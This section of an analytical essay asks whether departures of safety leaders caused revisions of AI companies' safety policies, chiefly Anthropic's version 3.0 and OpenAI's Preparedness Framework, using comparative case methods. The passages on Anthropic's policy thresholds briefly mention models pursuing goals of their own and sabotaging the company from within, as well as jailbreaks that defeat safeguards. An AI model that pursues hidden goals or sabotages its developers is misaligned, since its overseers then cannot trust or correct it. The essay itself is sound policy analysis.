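### Sharma's resignation and version 3.0

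Sharma confirmed his resignation in a post on 9 February, which NDTV (2026) reproduced. He wrote that it was his last day and attached a letter to colleagues. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reports that the letter cited global crises and pressures inside the organisation.

Saying that "Anthropic dropped its pause" oversimplifies the change to the policy. Version 2.2 still described the policy as Anthropic's public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But GovAI points out that the policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

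Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from looser commitments, and promises to delay a highly capable model only if the company has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards. It kept the protections already in place. The looser default is the outcome to explain, and the first step towards it came sixteen months before Sharma left.

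GovAI identifies Holden Karnofsky as the person who led the redesign. Karnofsky wrote that he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main focus, and began pushing for the new version that February. He described the process as long and effortful. He has an interest in making the redesign look well thought out, but he gave a specific start date that many colleagues could contradict. He also took significant responsibility for a change he expected to upset people, so he is less likely to have exaggerated his role.

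A year of work doesn't rule out a departure effect, because Sharma might have been the reason it took a year. But it's hard to fit everything the release involved into fifteen days. Along with version 3.0, Anthropic published a roadmap of safety goals and its first Risk Report, a new kind of document on the dangers of its models. Karnofsky had circulated previews for comment before then. The board also has to approve any change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

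Suppose someone starts out 20% sure that the old default would have survived if Sharma had stayed. If Anthropic loses one safety leader a year, the timing could raise this to 53% at most. But the redesign was a year old and almost finished when he left. That evidence might have a 5% chance of appearing if Sharma was the obstacle and a 60% chance if he wasn't, which lowers the probability to 9%. If the researcher noticed the case only because a resignation came first, the timing shouldn't count, and the probability is 2%. These likelihoods are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong to make the departure the leading explanation.

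The policy change more plausibly contributed to Sharma's departure than resulted from it. Staff discussed the new policy before its release, so Sharma could have known about it and left partly because of it. In his letter, he mentions constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", which may have meant that he had lost an argument over the pause or that he was unhappy about product deadlines. A researcher would need Sharma's comments on a draft, or a statement from him about the policy, to tell which.

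Later revisions give slight further evidence against a departure effect. If Sharma had been holding back a company that wanted looser rules, Anthropic should have loosened them further after he left. Instead, on 29 April, less than three months after his departure, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. This is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because the company may have been responding to criticism of version 3.0.

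### Which motive for version 3.0?

Insiders emphasised different reasons. Karnofsky wrote that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. The old policy set some targets that he thought the company could not reach in time, including protecting its models against theft by state-backed attackers. Admitting that a model had crossed the relevant threshold would have meant an expensive pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models were still below it. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

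Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasised competitors instead. Version 3.0 supports his account. Anthropic attributes the change there to a collective action problem, in which the least careful companies set the pace if one careful company pauses and the others don't. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

These motives are compatible, and one partly depends on the other. A pause would hurt Anthropic so much largely because competitors would carry on. Without them, Anthropic could admit that a model was dangerous, stop for a year and lose much less, so the flaw that worried Karnofsky would be less serious. The promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead also suggests that competition was essential to the change, although Anthropic gives up little by making that promise if it doesn't expect to have such a lead.

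Some reports suggested that the US government had put pressure on Anthropic. Pressure in early 2026 can't have started a redesign that began in February 2025, though it might have affected the publication date or the final wording. In its announcement, Anthropic instead listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, because it had hoped that governments would make everyone adopt the stricter safeguards. Karnofsky, however, wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and had not prompted the revision.

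Growing model capability may also explain the timing of the change. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to develop a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, the day after Sharma left, Anthropic wrote that its newest model was below this threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that the model had crossed it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the duty to develop such a case. Karnofsky wanted to make the change before the old commitments came into force, and thought that making it at the last possible moment would look much worse.

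### A looser clause with no known departure

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. No safety leader is known to have left the company in the three months before the change.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The standard was partly meant to stop amateurs from using a model to make weapons. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats its safeguards, than through theft by an employee. The other danger that called for the standard was a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

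That argument might be sound, but it doesn't explain the date, because the same reasoning was available months earlier. Staff may have examined the standard closely only when they had to apply it. Or perhaps Anthropic's security would have failed the old test and passed the new one. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had understood the standard to cover technical employees with authorised access to the models, which he called an unrealistic goal in the time available. This makes the second explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ever broke its own policy. A security assessment from early May 2025 would be the best evidence.

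The comparison suggests an explanation for several cases: companies loosen a clause when it is about to constrain them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before having to meet it, and rewrote its policy as it became hard to rule out that its models had reached a research threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its policy when its models were already outperforming most human writers in its tests. A departure preceded only two of these three changes.

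At a leading AI company, some policy clause is about to become burdensome in almost any month, so this explanation passes the method of agreement as easily as "the company had competitors" does. That makes its presence across cases weak evidence of causation. In Anthropic's case, Karnofsky's account of the pressure that the thresholds created provides further evidence from inside the company. No comparable evidence is public in the OpenAI case, so the explanation there is still a hypothesis to investigate.

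### Departures with no revision

OpenAI is the other kind of negative case, in which safety leaders left but no policy revision soon followed. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and the company dissolved their team, but it did not publish a revised Preparedness Framework until April 2025, eleven months later. Four more safety leaders left or changed jobs between July and November 2024, and no revision followed within three months of any of those moves.

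This refutes the claim that a departure is enough to produce a quick revision. It is weaker evidence against a delayed effect, because OpenAI was revising the framework by February 2025 and may have started well before. The framework was only five months old when Sutskever and Leike left, and they ran a different team from the one in charge of it, so there may have been no proposal for them to block. A company can also stop following a clause long before deleting it, as OpenAI did with its promise to test fine-tuned models, and that change would not appear in a list of published revisions.

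The table puts the cases together, using a three-month window.

| | Revision | No revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Departure beforehand** | OpenAI, April 2025; Anthropic, February 2026. These refute only the claim that revisions never follow departures. | OpenAI after May 2024. This refutes "a departure is always enough". |
| **No known departure** | Anthropic, May 2025. This refutes "a departure is always needed". | OpenAI, December 2023 to May 2024. This refutes neither claim, but researchers need such periods to compare rates. |

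No cell can refute the claim that departures sometimes contribute to policy changes. What happened at Anthropic in May 2025 has no bearing on whether Candela's exit changed the persuasion clause. The top left cell can't confirm the claim either, because Sharma's resignation and Candela's move would belong there even if neither had any effect.

The word "known" also matters. If Anthropic quietly reassigned a safety leader in April 2025, its security change belongs in the top row, and the table no longer has an example of a revision without a departure.

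### Always, or more often?

A weaker general claim is that departures make revisions more likely. Counterexamples can't refute it, and the same table that shows revisions don't always follow departures may even support it. Sekhon shows this with a dispute about revolutions. Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats contributed to the revolutions in France, Russia and China. Barbara Geddes replied with cases from Latin America, where seven serious military defeats were not followed by a revolution within twenty years, two revolutions occurred without a defeat, and only Bolivia had both.

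Geddes's counterexamples show that foreign threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for revolution. But Geddes labelled the fourth cell, for cases with neither a defeat nor a revolution, "all others" without counting them. Sekhon counted them in twenty-year periods and conservatively found about 34. Revolution therefore followed one in eight defeats, but occurred in only about one in eighteen of the periods without a defeat. These figures fit the weaker version of Skocpol's claim, that foreign threat makes revolution more likely, fairly well. Sekhon adds that this still wouldn't establish a cause, because a weak state might attract both invaders and revolutionaries.

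The same calculation works for OpenAI. Of the 28 months from May 2024 to August 2026, 19 had a safety leader's departure in that month or the two before. OpenAI revised its framework in one of those 19 months (5%) and in none of the other nine. This difference fits the claim but gives it almost no support, because it depends on a single revision. If that revision had come in one of the other nine months, the rate would have been 11% in those months and 0% in the 19.

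More cases would help, and perhaps only a few are needed. Mahoney and Terrie cite calculations in which five consistent cases give 95% confidence that a cause is necessary, and seven give the same confidence that it is usually necessary. But those calculations hold only if the cases don't influence one another.

### Companies that copy each other

Researchers call this Galton's problem. If neighbouring societies share a custom because one borrowed it from another, they aren't separate evidence about what produces the custom. Statistics doesn't easily solve this problem. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998) describes an essay in which Stephens found that statistical and comparative methods can have similar difficulties identifying causes.

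The problem is severe for safety frameworks. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. Anthropic adopted it first, hoping that others would follow, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. GovAI counts eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

Some of the dependence is written into the policies. Anthropic now promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and no more costly to implement. A stricter rule at one company could therefore lead to a stricter rule at Anthropic, even if neither company's staff changed. Weaker rules can spread too, and GovAI worries that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

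Copying between companies can mislead a researcher in both directions. Suppose company A drops a clause because its safety leader left, and companies B and C then copy A. If B and C lost nobody, they look like two cases against the importance of departures, although A's departure led to all three changes. If B and C also lost safety leaders, they look like two more cases in favour, although those departures didn't affect their policies. Either way, the only decision to explain is A's, and the useful evidence about B and C is whether their drafters worked from A's text.

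People also move between the companies. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and Hawley reports that Dylan Scandinaro, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, became OpenAI's head of preparedness. If Schulman's move weakened the defence of safety commitments at OpenAI and strengthened it at Anthropic, comparing the two companies would count his influence twice and exaggerate the effect of losing him. In Seawright's notation, Y₂,C would no longer describe a company unaffected by the departure.

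OpenAI's unpublished rewrite of its framework may be the next such case. If it softens the duty to halt development, the departure of safety leaders in the summer of 2026 will be one possible explanation. Another will be Anthropic's version 3.0, which argues that no company should have to stop alone, and which OpenAI's drafters had had months to read by the time those leaders left. Before treating the new text as evidence about the effect of Heidecke, Agarwal or Scandinaro leaving, a researcher should check whether it uses Anthropic's reasoning and whether companies that kept their safety leaders have made the same change.
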